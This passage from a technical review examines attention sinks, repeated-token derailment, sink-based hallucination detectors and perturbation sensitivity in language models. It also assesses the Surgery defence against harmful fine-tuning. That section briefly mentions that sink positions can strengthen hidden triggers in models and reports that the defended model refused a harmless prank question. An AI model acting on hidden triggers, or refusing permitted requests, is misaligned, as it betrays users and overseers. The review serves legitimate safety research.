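The mechanism also varies between words and models. Long runs of "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not create sinks in Llama 2, and the proof alone does not explain why. The other models also have sink neurons, but Llama 2 is the only one in which Yona and colleagues found the first attention layer's method of marking the first token. They acknowledge that the patch does not remove the underlying weakness. Their proof does not depend on sink neurons, so a long enough run could still make the instruction's effect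 negligible in a patched model.

### Whether the study measured leakage

The study provides much less evidence about leaked training data than about derailment. The Llama models' training data is not public, so Yona and colleagues used Pythia-12B, whose training data is public. Given a repeated common word, the model produced a passage about 3D printing that resembled a page in its training data, though as a paraphrase rather than a copy. By Cooper and colleagues' standard, establishing memorization from such a match requires a comparison with similar text from outside the training set. 3D printing is also a common subject, so a model could describe its basic steps without having memorized any particular page.

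Yona and colleagues did not measure a leakage rate, and the four models in which they identified sink neurons did not include Pythia-12B. They say it remains unclear how sinks might lead to leakage. The link between the two is therefore descriptive at best, and the paper does not show that the patch reduces leakage.

The convergence proof suggests one possible explanation. If the last hidden state comes to resemble that of a word standing alone, the model has lost the instruction and may continue as if starting a new document, producing generic text, memorized text or more of the same word. Researchers could test this by comparing how often a model reproduces training text after a long repeated run of a word and after that word on its own.

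### Instability or a misfiring circuit

In one sense, the failure fits the idea of representation instability. The norms of the repeated words rise abruptly at one layer, the hidden states leave their normal range, and the output then goes wrong. Holding one neuron at its normal level reportedly prevents the failure without teaching the model anything new, the kind of result the instability account predicts.

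However, each additional copy of the token influences the hidden states less than the one before, so the states settle towards a fixed point and do not become more sensitive as the run gets longer. That point is a normal state for a first token, and the sink neurons respond to it as they usually do. The error is that the model treats a later token as the first, so the failure is better described as a circuit misfiring on unusual input than as a small disturbance growing.

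A test of how quickly small perturbations grow might miss the repeated-token failure, because the states are converging. Checking later positions for norms as large as the first token's would probably catch it, but in Llama 2 this check would also flag the first full stop in many ordinary prompts. Counting the flagged tokens would help separate the two cases, because a long run of repeated tokens produces many of them.

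## Attention sink scores in hallucination and harmful fine-tuning

Few users would type the input that triggers the repeated-token failure, but two studies from 2026 connect attention sinks with more common failures. One uses sink scores to detect wrong answers. The other changes how strongly a model's heads attend to sinks, to try to protect it from harmful fine-tuning. The detector works fairly well on questions like those in its training data, and the defence reduces harmful compliance, but there is much less evidence that sinks cause either failure.

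### A detector built on sink scores

*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) describes SinkProbe, a small classifier that estimates whether a finished answer is a hallucination. SinkProbe uses every head's attention weights over the prompt and answer together. For each head, it calculates every token's sink score, which is the average attention the token receives from later tokens. It keeps the k highest scores, but not which tokens they belong to. It then joins the scores from all heads into one vector, and a logistic regression trained on these vectors gives each score a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability. Llama 3.2 3B has 672 heads, so keeping ten scores per head produces 6,720 numbers per answer.

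The researchers tested four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on seven datasets. TriviaQA and NQ-Open contain factual questions, SQuADv2 tests reading comprehension, TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions, and HaluEvalQA is a hallucination benchmark. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and UMWP includes unanswerable maths problems. GPT-4.1 compared each answer with a reference, except on GSM8K, where a program checked the result. The study therefore counts any wrong answer as a hallucination, including an arithmetic error. The researchers left out answers that were too long or that the judge could not verify, which removed about a quarter of the answers for Llama 3.1 8B on HaluEvalQA.

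The table shows the average AUROC over five rounds, each of which tested the classifier on a different fifth of the dataset. The first number is for SinkProbe and the second is for the best of six other attention-based detectors.

| Dataset | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi 3.5 (4B) | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral-Nemo (12B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.845 / 0.835 | 0.854 / 0.845 | 0.824 / 0.826 | 0.811 / 0.841 |
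| HaluEvalQA | 0.847 / 0.846 | 0.846 / 0.835 | 0.890 / 0.881 | 0.849 / 0.837 |
| NQ-Open | 0.758 / 0.754 | 0.821 / 0.820 | 0.789 / 0.787 | 0.787 / 0.782 |
| SQuADv2 | 0.769 / 0.765 | 0.764 / 0.780 | 0.798 / 0.787 | 0.790 / 0.783 |
| TriviaQA | 0.835 / 0.827 | 0.877 / 0.866 | 0.88 / 0.874 | 0.878 / 0.866 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.785 / 0.771 | 0.761 / 0.797 | 0.778 / 0.775 | 0.821 / 0.811 |
| UMWP | 0.757 / 0.809 | 0.896 / 0.877 | 0.879 / 0.838 | 0.876 / 0.866 |

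SinkProbe had the highest score in 23 of the 28 combinations, but typically led by only about 0.01 in those cases. On TruthfulQA, its score had a standard deviation of at least 0.04 across the five rounds for every model. The researchers also tried nine values of k and reported the best, which gives SinkProbe a small advantage over methods without such a setting. The results show that sink scores contain information about wrong answers, but they don't show that sink scores contain much more of it than other summaries of attention.

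### The link with Laplacian eigenvalues

One reason for the similar results is that some of the rivals measure nearly the same thing. Binkowski's earlier detector, from *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025), treats a head's attention weights as a graph in which the tokens are nodes and the weights are links. It computes the graph's Laplacian, which is D − A. Here A is the matrix of attention weights, and D is a diagonal matrix that holds the average attention each token receives. Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so every entry above the diagonal is zero. The eigenvalues of such a matrix are its diagonal entries:

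λ(i) = s(i) − A(i, i)

where s(i) is the sink score of token i and A(i, i) is its attention to itself. The earlier detector was therefore using sink scores with self-attention subtracted.

The subtraction matters most for the first token, whose attention weight on itself is always 1. In the earlier example, where the four tokens' weights on it were 1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, its sink score of 0.85 becomes an eigenvalue of −0.15. The first token's eigenvalue can't be positive, however strong a sink it is. The earlier detector keeps only the largest eigenvalues, so it may discard the token that SinkProbe usually ranks first.

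Sink scores are less closely related to the other competing methods. LookbackLens, for example, compares attention to the answer so far with attention to the prompt. Binkowski and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio has no algebraic relation to sink scores. The two are connected only because attention weights add up to 1, so a strong sink leaves less attention for other tokens.

### Which sinks carry the signal

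The highest-scoring token is almost always in the prompt, usually the start marker. Lower-ranked sinks are more often in the answer, especially on GSM8K. SinkProbe improved most as k rose from 2 to 5, so these lower-ranked sinks seem to add much of the useful information. The lower-ranked sinks are mostly punctuation, spaces and formatting markers, in both correct and incorrect answers.

Binkowski and colleagues also trained a version of the classifier with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It kept between 1% and 4% of the scores, mainly from the middle and final layers. A positive weight means that a higher sink score makes a hallucination more likely, and a negative weight means the opposite. The researchers ranked the layers by the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the ranking does not show whether models attend more or less to sinks when they answer incorrectly, and SinkProbe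 provides no single measure of instability that rises before a failure.

The researchers conclude that the most informative sinks have unusually large value vectors. A token that receives a lot of attention can dominate a head's output if its value vector is long. The evidence is indirect. In Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers compared the size of attention outputs in hallucinated and correct answers, layer by layer, on GSM8K and NQ-Open. The difference peaked in the middle layers, where the classifier's weights were also large, but the two patterns diverged in some other layers. The researchers say this does not establish causation.

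If the conclusion is right, SinkProbe relies partly on tokens that are not sinks in the usual sense, since a typical sink has a short value vector. A high sink score alone cannot distinguish these tokens from typical sinks.

### Answer length and simpler baselines

Binkowski and colleagues compared SinkProbe only with other attention-based methods, not with answer length or the model's confidence in its own words. Sink scores tend to fall as texts get longer. A token near the end also has few tokens after it, so its score averages only a few weights, and the last token's score is its attention to itself. Long and short answers can therefore have different top scores even if they are equally accurate.

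*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested such simple baselines on three of the same datasets, NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA, and found that wrong answers tended to be longer. With Llama 3.1 8B, the length of a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.671, the variation in length across ten sampled answers reached 0.751, and the model's perplexity on its own answer reached 0.784.

Perplexity scored 0.767 on NQ-Open, 0.758 on SQuAD and 0.826 on TriviaQA. SinkProbe's scores for the same model were higher by about 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, respectively. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and judges. Perplexity also has the advantage of requiring no labelled examples. To meet the standard for predictive evidence, SinkProbe would have to add predictive value beyond a baseline like perplexity on the same answers.

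### Transfer to other questions

To be predictive, a measure must also work on new kinds of data. Binkowski and colleagues trained and tested SinkProbe within each dataset, so their results do not show whether it transfers to others. The closest available test is in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, which trained the Laplacian detector on one dataset and tested it on others, using Llama 3.1 8B.

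| Test dataset | Trained on TriviaQA | Trained on the test dataset's own questions |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| NQ-Open | 0.818 | 0.827 |
| HaluEvalQA | 0.813 | 0.873 |
| SQuADv2 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| CoQA | 0.702 | 0.830 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.522 | 0.829 |

The detector's performance barely dropped between TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which contain similar questions. It dropped more on CoQA, which contains questions within conversations, and was little better than guessing on TruthfulQA. Training on TruthfulQA and testing elsewhere gave an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.63. The researchers suggest this may be due to TruthfulQA's small size or its imbalance between right and wrong answers. Another possibility is that a model behaves differently when it repeats a popular misconception than when it guesses at an unfamiliar fact.

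SinkProbe might have the same weakness, because it uses closely related numbers and often has far more of them than training examples. For Llama 3.2 3B on TruthfulQA, the best k was 50, which gave 33,600 numbers per answer, and there were only 763 answers. Using fewer heads might help. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports that an attention-based detector for speech models transferred better to new data with about 100 heads than with all of them. A new language model with a different number of heads would still need its own classifier.

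*PARALLAX* (2026), a broader test of 22 hallucination detectors on six collections of text, gives more reason for caution. Some detectors reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 1.00 when the answers had been written in advance and fed to the model, but fell to near chance once the researchers removed telltale patterns in the wording. SinkProbe's results do not have this problem, because each model wrote its own answers. On RAGTruth, which tests answers based on retrieved documents, all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57, and none was significantly better than chance. SinkProbe's seven datasets do not include RAGTruth.

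Like SinkProbe, *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) found the signal concentrated in the middle layers. But in van Dijk's results, it was strongest on factual tokens such as names and numbers, rather than on punctuation and formatting.

### Changing sinks to reduce hallucination

Binkowski and colleagues call sink scores a correlational signal and leave it to future work to test whether changing sinks reduces hallucination. SinkProbe also uses the attention weights of a complete answer, so an unusual pattern could be a consequence of the error rather than its cause.

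*KVSmooth* (2026) describes several such interventions in models that process both images and text. OPERA found that certain tokens with little meaning attract attention throughout a reply, and that this correlates strongly with hallucination. AttnReal moves attention from sinks in the text to the image, while FarSight reserves some attention for later context. If moving attention to the image reduces false descriptions, the improvement could come from the extra visual information rather than the weaker sink. *KVSmooth* points out that this work does not explain why sinks would trigger hallucinations.

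### Sink divergence and the Surgery defence

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, tried to use attention sinks to prevent harmful fine-tuning. In their setting, a company fine-tunes a model on a customer's partly harmful file. The company also has its own set of harmful requests with both harmful answers and refusals. Earlier safety research cited in the paper found that sink positions can make hidden triggers in unlearned models more effective.

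Their method first identifies the sink token k, the token that receives the most attention across all heads. The sink value of head h on a text X is the average attention that the other tokens give to k:

α_h(X) = (1 / |N_k|) Σ A_h(i, k)

where N_k is the set of all tokens except k, |N_k| is their number, and A_h(i, k) is the weight that token i gives to k in head h. Unlike the sink score, this average excludes the token's attention to itself. In the four-token example above, the first token's sink value is 0.8 instead of 0.85.

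Sink divergence compares a head's sink values on the two kinds of answer:

d_h = α_h(X_m) − α_h(X_r)

where X_m contains harmful requests with harmful answers and X_r contains harmful requests with refusals. If a head gives the sink 60% of its attention on the first set and 55% on the second, its divergence is 0.05. Despite its name, the quantity does not measure how far hidden states move apart.

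Surgery adds a penalty on positive divergence to the usual training loss:

minimize f(w) + λ (1 / |H|) Σ ReLU(d_h)

Here f(w) is the loss on the customer's data with weights w, H is the set of all heads, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so only heads with positive divergence add to the penalty. With the usual λ = 300, if half the heads had a divergence of 0.01 and the rest were negative, the penalty would be 1.5. At each training step, the method samples a batch of the customer's data, a batch of harmful answers and a batch of refusals.

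### Results of the defence

Liu and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B. In the standard setup, 10% of the 1,000 examples in the customer's file were harmful and the rest were GSM8K maths problems. They compared Surgery with ordinary fine-tuning and six other defences. The table shows Llama 3's percentage of unsafe replies to harmful requests from three benchmarks.

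| Benchmark | No defence | Best other defence | Surgery | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 27.60 | 14.80 | 8.90 | 5.90 |
| HarmBench | 28.75 | 20.75 | 9.50 | 11.25 |
| SORRY-Bench | 30.91 | 22.50 | 12.95 | 9.55 |

The harmful training examples came from an enriched version of BeaverTails, so the larger gains on the other two benchmarks suggest that the defence does not depend on requests being similar to those examples. The defence also preserved maths ability, with 68.5% accuracy compared with 64.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

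The advantage was less consistent across models and settings. On BeaverTails, Surgery beat the best other defence by 5.9 points on Qwen but by only 1.3 points on Gemma. Its maths accuracy on Gemma was also 3.3 points lower than that defence's. Raising λ from 300 to 500 increased Qwen's unsafe replies from 11.3% to 22.2%. At ten times the usual learning rate, Llama 3 with Surgery gave 23.3% unsafe replies and solved only 6.2% of the maths problems, although most of the other defences also failed badly on maths.

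Liu and colleagues did not test whether the defended model also refuses harmless requests, but one of their examples suggests that it might. When they asked how to tie someone's shoelaces together unnoticed, the model refused, while the models with the other defences all explained the prank. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a greater tendency to refuse anything that sounds improper.

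### Whether heads with positive divergence cause harm

Liu and colleagues propose that positive sink divergence identifies the heads involved in learning harmful behaviour. Their first argument is that more heads have positive divergence when more of the customer's file is harmful. With Lisa, one of the other defences, the number rose from 553 to 580 of Llama 3 8B's 1,024 heads (54.0% to 56.6%) as the harmful share of the file went from 0 to 0.5. However, a tiny change can switch the sign of a divergence close to zero. More than half of the heads also had positive divergence when the file contained no harmful examples, so the sign alone is a poor indicator of what a head has learned from them.

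The divergence may also reflect text length, since sink values depend on it and refusals are often short, while harmful answers can run to several paragraphs. Liu and colleagues do not report comparing harmful answers with refusals of the same length.

Their second argument comes from disabling heads by setting their outputs to zero, but the paper contradicts itself about the result. According to one sentence, disabling heads with positive divergence made the model more harmful, and disabling heads with negative divergence made it less harmful. The paragraph's heading, the figure caption and the argument that follows all give the opposite result. The second version is probably the intended one, since the defence is based on it, but the text gives no scores to confirm this.

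Even on that reading, the experiment would not isolate the effect of sinks, because setting a head's output to zero removes everything the head contributes, including information from ordinary tokens. Comparing the two groups helps rule out general damage, since both lose heads. The comparison would be more convincing with a test of whether the models could still answer harmless requests usefully.

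### Sinks or labelled examples

Surgery might work because it trains the model on labelled examples of harmful answers and refusals, regardless of which internal quantity it penalizes. The penalty changes all the model's weights, and the model has to process the two kinds of answer differently to reduce it. Most of the other defences do not use the labels this way. Lisa, for example, alternates between training on the customer's data and on examples of safe behaviour, but does not contrast the safe examples with harmful answers.

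An experiment in the paper's appendix supports this explanation. Liu and colleagues kept the same labelled data but replaced sink divergence with a measure of how much the length of each head's activation vector differs between harmful answers and refusals. The table shows the results with the best penalty strength they found for this alternative.

| Method | Llama 3: unsafe replies | Llama 3: maths accuracy | Gemma 2: unsafe replies | Gemma 2: maths accuracy |
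|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 27.6% | 64.7% | 27.3% | 77.0% |
| Penalty on activation length | 9.4% | 69.3% | 11.6% | 81.0% |
| Penalty on sink divergence | 8.9% | 68.5% | 8.2% | 77.1% |

The alternative achieved about 97% of Surgery's reduction in unsafe replies on Llama 3 and 82% on Gemma, with higher maths accuracy on both. Most of the reduction therefore does not require penalising sinks, though sinks may explain the remaining difference, which is substantial on Gemma.

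The two penalties also target different heads. The signs of sink divergence and of the activation difference disagreed for 508 heads, about half of the total, which is roughly what we would expect from two unrelated measures that each split the heads evenly. If positive sink divergence identified the heads that learn harmful behaviour, a penalty that selects heads almost independently of it should not work nearly as well.

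Surgery also reduced unsafe replies on Llama 3 from 15.1% to 5.5% when the customer's file contained no harmful examples, so blocking such examples can't explain that improvement. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, and the penalty may have prevented some of that. A simpler explanation is that the company's own labelled data provided additional safety training.

The study provides interventional evidence that a penalty based on these labels reduces harmful compliance, but only weak evidence that sinks are responsible. A more direct test would reverse the penalty, training heads to attend more to the sink on harmful answers than on refusals. The case for a causal role would be much stronger if this made the model less safe with the same data and a penalty of similar size. If the model instead became as safe as it did under the original penalty, the direction of sink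 divergence would not matter.

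## Sensitivity to small perturbations in ordinary models

Perturbation sensitivity measures how much later hidden states or outputs change when a researcher slightly changes an earlier hidden state. Of the candidate measures, it is the closest to the everyday meaning of instability. Measuring it takes at least two runs of the model, whereas one run is enough for norms, massive activations and sink scores. In models that are working normally, sensitivity varies greatly with the direction of the change and the position of the hidden state. Many small changes have almost no effect, but others change the model's prediction.

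### Changing a hidden state

The researcher runs the model on a prompt and records the hidden state at one layer and one token, usually the last. In a second run, the researcher replaces that hidden state with a slightly altered copy and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. The response is the distance between the two runs' hidden states at a later layer. Some studies measure the change in output probabilities instead.

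The simplest way to alter a hidden state is to add a vector to it. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, did this near the start of GPT-2 Small, lengthening the added vector in 100 steps of 0.5. The hidden states there have a typical norm of about 56, so by the last step the added vector, with a length of 50, is almost as long as the hidden state.

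Adding a vector usually changes the hidden state's length as well as its direction. To separate the two, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotate the hidden state and keep its norm constant:

h(α) = cos(α) h + sin(α) ‖h‖ u

Here h is the original hidden state, α is the angle of rotation, and u is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to h. A rotation of 10° moves the hidden state by about 17% of its length. The experiments usually rotate the last token's state at layer 2 and measure the response at the second-to-last layer, so nearly the whole model lies between the two.

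### Stretching and shrinking

For very small changes, the Jacobian gives the response without a separate run for each direction. If δ is the change to a layer's input, the change in its output is approximately Jδ. Suppose that a hidden state has only two entries and that a layer's Jacobian is

J = [2, 0; 0, 0.5]

where the semicolon separates the rows. A change of 0.01 in the first entry becomes 0.02, and a change of 0.01 in the second becomes 0.005. The largest singular value of J is the greatest factor by which it can stretch any small change, which is 2 in this case.

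Over several layers, the Jacobians multiply. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent converts the greatest stretch over K layers into an average logarithmic rate:

Λ = (1/K) log σ_max(J_K … J_2 J_1)

where σ_max is the largest singular value of the product. If two successive layers both have the Jacobian above, a change in the first entry grows fourfold, and Λ = ln(4)/2 ≈ 0.69. Now suppose that the second layer instead halves the first entry and doubles the second. Each layer still has an exponent of 0.69 on its own, but the two layers together return every change to its original size, so their joint exponent is 0. High sensitivity in every layer therefore doesn't imply high sensitivity in the whole model.

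The largest singular value gives the worst-case stretch. Jaca and colleagues instead average the squared stretch over all directions, which gives (4 + 0.25)/2 = 2.125 for the example. The square root of this average, about 1.46, is the typical stretch for a change in a random direction.

A growing residual norm can also make an exponent positive. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025) found that layer outputs in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2 model grew by about 8% per layer between layers 10 and 38. That growth alone would give an exponent of about 0.075, even if the angle between two hidden states never changed.

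Chaos is irregular long-run motion that stays bounded while nearby paths separate. A positive exponent within one forward pass shows only that some small change grows over a fixed number of layers, so it does not establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that language models are chaotic systems.

For one token in Llama 3.1 8B, each layer's exact Jacobian has almost 17 million entries. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) computed 768 exact Jacobians from the middle block to the last for each of four models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and fitted power laws to their singular values. Under a power law, sensitivity falls off gradually across directions, with no natural dividing line between sensitive and insensitive ones.

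Layers also differ in how they transform small perturbations. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) examined the eigenvalues of each layer's average Jacobian in Llama 3.1 8B. Eigenvalues describe how a matrix scales and rotates vectors. The Jacobians' eigenvalues were widely spread in the early layers, contracted in the middle ones and spread out again in the late ones. About 98% of them came in complex pairs, which indicate rotation. That share alone is weak evidence about the effects of training, because a random matrix of the same size would have about 99%.

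### Stable regions and their boundaries

A Jacobian describes only the immediate neighbourhood of a hidden state. In an *Interim research report* on GPT-2, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) described activation plateaus, regions around normal hidden states where perturbations barely affect later computation. The effect rises suddenly beyond the edge of a plateau.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, mapped these regions by moving from one prompt's hidden state to another's. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was", followed by either "very" or "in". The model's top prediction was "quiet" after the first and "a" after the second. Janiak and colleagues replaced the last token's hidden state after the first layer with

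h(t) = A + t(B − A)

where A and B are the two prompts' hidden states and t rises from 0 to 1 in 50 values. In Qwen2-0.5B, the final hidden state barely moved at first, changed abruptly over a short part of the path and then levelled off again. The difference between the logits of the two top predictions followed much the same pattern.

For similar prompts, such as two about a cloud of "mist" or "dust" rising from a book, the final hidden state moved at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues suggest that such prompts lie in the same stable region. The curves are only indirect evidence for this. They show each distance as a share of the total distance between the two outputs, so a straight line means that the output changed evenly but doesn't show how much it changed. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was also weaker in larger Qwen2 models.

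To test the effect of size and training, they sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. In untrained OLMo models, the median curve was close to a straight line. It became steeper as training progressed, and this steepening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter one. Sharp changes in a model's response are therefore a normal result of training. Among fully trained OLMo and Qwen2 models, the changes were sharper in larger models.

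The regions are also much larger than the areas in which no internal unit switches on or off. On a path that appeared to cross one boundary, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B switched sign. Janiak and colleagues saw similar regions in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma 2 9B, perhaps because they tested a different version of Gemma or rotated hidden states instead of mixing them.

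In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (October 2026) compared hidden states from real text with artificial ones in Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They rotated hidden states around a full circle and measured how fast the output changed at each angle. When a circle passed through two real hidden states, the output changed slowly near each of them and quickly in between, which formed a barrier between the two. Artificial hidden states with similar statistics had no barrier between them. The height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model.

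Sensitivity at the hidden state itself did not separate real from artificial states, so a monitor that computed only the local Jacobian could miss a state that ordinary text would not produce. The change in norm was more informative, because artificial states often shrank over the next few layers while real ones grew moderately. The artificial states' growth rate gradually approached normal. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, with layers moving an unusual state back towards the regions that ordinary text occupies.

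They also tested whether these regions affect the model's output. In Llama, hidden states from English, Chinese and Greek text lay in separate regions. Adding the difference between the average Chinese and English states, scaled by one strength tuned for all tokens, made the model predict Chinese tokens after English web text 74.8% of the time. Choosing the strength separately for each token, to place the hidden state at the least sensitive point of the neighbouring region, raised this to 77.9%. The gain is modest, but it is interventional evidence that the regions affect the output language.

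### How layers build a plateau

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the shape of plateaus to the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large. As they mixed two prompts' hidden states, they held the outputs of either the attention blocks or the feed-forward blocks at their average values. Fixing the feed-forward outputs eliminated the plateaus, while fixing the attention outputs made little difference. Plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without LayerNorm, so they do not depend on the damping effect of normalization. But that version was fine-tuned from an ordinary GPT-2, and a model trained from scratch without LayerNorm might behave differently.

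The plateaus became flatter and their boundaries sharper with each additional layer between the change and the measurement. A simple calculation illustrates why. Suppose that t is a hidden state's position between two prompts and that every layer replaces t with

3t² − 2t³

This curve is flat at 0 and 1 and has a slope of 1.5 in the middle. A state that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03 over five layers. A state that starts at 0.6 ends at 0.97, so the gap between the two grows from 0.2 to 0.94. The same layers make states that start at 0 and 0.2 almost identical, although the initial gap is also 0.2.

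In GPT-2 Large, the feed-forward blocks' Jacobians had a clear spike in size at the boundary, as this account predicts. Depth also makes sensitivities harder to compare. A perturbation at layer 2 passes through many more layers than one at layer 20, so two studies that perturb the same model at different layers can report very different sensitivities.

### The angle at which a plateau breaks

A model's response depends on the direction of the perturbation as well as on position. In GPT-2 Small, Giglemiani and colleagues moved hidden states either towards another real hidden state or towards a random point with the same overall statistics. The response rose most steeply after an average of 41 steps towards a real state and 52 towards a random point. Heimersheim and Mendel had reported the same kind of difference, but a later edit to their report expresses less confidence in it and says that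 the choice of baseline may explain much of it.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used stricter controls. They measured the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest rotation at which the response passes a threshold. They computed each direction as the average difference between hidden states over at least 30 pairs of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The 33 directions covered 14 concepts (including gender, wealth and tense), 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages.

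They had first planned to use one threshold for every direction, but perturbing the most sensitive direction changed the output probabilities up to about 70 times as much as perturbing the least sensitive one. The least sensitive directions never reached a common threshold, while the most sensitive ones passed it at tiny angles. They therefore set a separate threshold for each pair of directions, at half the smaller of the two maximum responses.

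The main test asks whether the model is more sensitive to a single concept than to a mixture of two. For each pair, the researchers measured the breaking angle for many mixtures and fitted the equation

(s cos φ / s₁)ᵖ + (s sin φ / s₂)ᵖ = 1

The angle φ sets the mixture, from 0° for only the first direction to 90° for only the second. The sine of the angle at which the mixture breaks the plateau is s, and s₁ and s₂ are the sines for each direction alone. If p is 2, mixing neither helps nor hurts, after allowing for the sensitivity of each direction. If p is greater than 2, a mixture needs a larger rotation to break the plateau. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B.

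| Directions | How the researchers chose them | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts and languages | Differences between matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Frequently active directions from a tool that splits hidden states into parts | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Sensitivity search | Search for directions with a large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Random differences | Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
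| Principal components | Directions in which hidden states vary most | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | Uniformly random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The random differences are the most useful control, because they come from real hidden states but represent no shared concept. The values for concepts and languages were similar in five other models: Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B. Across all the models, layers and measures of response tested, the mean was between 2.24 and 2.63.

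The effect is modest. For two equally sensitive directions, the equation implies that an even mixture breaks the plateau when s is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as for either direction alone. With the median p of 2.3, that factor is about 1.05, so if each direction breaks the plateau at 30°, the mixture breaks it at about 31.5°. The 70-fold range in overall sensitivity matters far more when choosing a direction to test.

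Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the result as a sign of error correction for individual features. Many researchers think that language models represent more features than a hidden state has entries, which would force the features to overlap and interfere. A model that computes with such features should suppress accidental mixtures but still respond to the features themselves. With p = 2, the model could not favour that many directions over their mixtures. Consistent with this account, p fell from about 2.4 to 2.0 as the two researchers gradually rotated the concept directions towards random ones.

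They acknowledge that plateaus might instead reflect a general robustness acquired in training, or a tendency to move hidden states back to the surface where normal ones lie. In preliminary experiments, they also found directions with a high p that did not otherwise behave like features. The prompts had only five tokens, and the response varied from prompt to prompt. In the wealth and gender example, each concept had a larger effect than a typical random direction in most prompts at every angle, but the share of prompts was as low as 63% at some angles.

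### How training changes stretching

Plateaus might suggest that training makes every layer less sensitive. Farid found the opposite in the direction that each layer stretches most. His experiment used public checkpoints of two Pythia models, saved at different points in training. He estimated the largest singular value σ of each layer's Jacobian and subtracted the growth of the residual norm:

relative exponent = log σ − log(‖x(l+1)‖ / ‖x(l)‖)

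If a layer stretches its most sensitive direction by a factor of 3 while the norm grows by a factor of 1.5, the relative exponent is ln(3/1.5) ≈ 0.69. Farid also measured the greatest stretch across the whole model. He divided the logarithm of that stretch by the sum of the separate layers' log σ values to see how well the layers' most stretched directions line up. This ratio, which he calls κ, is 1 when each layer's most stretched direction matches the next layer's most sensitive one.

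| Measure | Pythia-70M, untrained | Pythia-70M, trained | Pythia-160M, untrained | Pythia-160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean relative exponent per layer | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole model | 0.87 | About 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Alignment, κ | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

In Pythia-160M, an exponent of 0.59 corresponds to a stretch of about 1.8 times per layer beyond the growth of the norm, and an exponent of 2.17 corresponds to about 8.8 times. The exponent of the whole model rose much less than the per-layer exponent because the directions stretched by successive layers became less aligned. After training, the greatest stretch across all 12 layers was about a thousandfold, including norm growth. It would have been more than ten trillionfold if the most stretched directions had aligned perfectly.

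In Pythia-70M, the whole model's exponent was nearly constant from step 4,000 of 143,000, while the average exponent of the separate layers was still rising at the last checkpoint. Someone who measured only single layers could conclude that the model was becoming steadily less stable, even though its overall response had hardly changed since early in training.

The experiment was very small. The models had 70 million and 160 million parameters, with 6 and 12 layers. Llama 3.1 8B is about 50 times as large as the bigger one. Farid used eight prompts and 16-token contexts, repeating shorter prompts to fill the context. The correction for norm growth uses one norm for all 16 tokens, so a single token with a massive activation could dominate it. It is still unknown whether larger models show the same pattern with longer texts, or whether κ is connected to robustness.

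The results are compatible with plateaus because the plateau studies used different perturbations. Farid measured the most sensitive direction for extremely small changes to all the tokens at once. The plateau studies made larger changes to one token, along chosen or random directions, most of which are far less sensitive than the worst case.

### Why one sensitivity score says little

A language model has to amplify some small differences. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. If each of 32 layers shrank all differences by 20%, the hidden states of the sentences with and without "not" would end up less than 0.1% as far apart as they began, and the model could hardly distinguish them. Farid describes a related result, that very deep networks can be trained only if their random starting weights neither shrink nor amplify differences too much.

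High sensitivity also marks useful boundaries in trained networks. Farid cites a study of simple classifier networks in which finite-time Lyapunov exponents were highest along the boundaries between classes.

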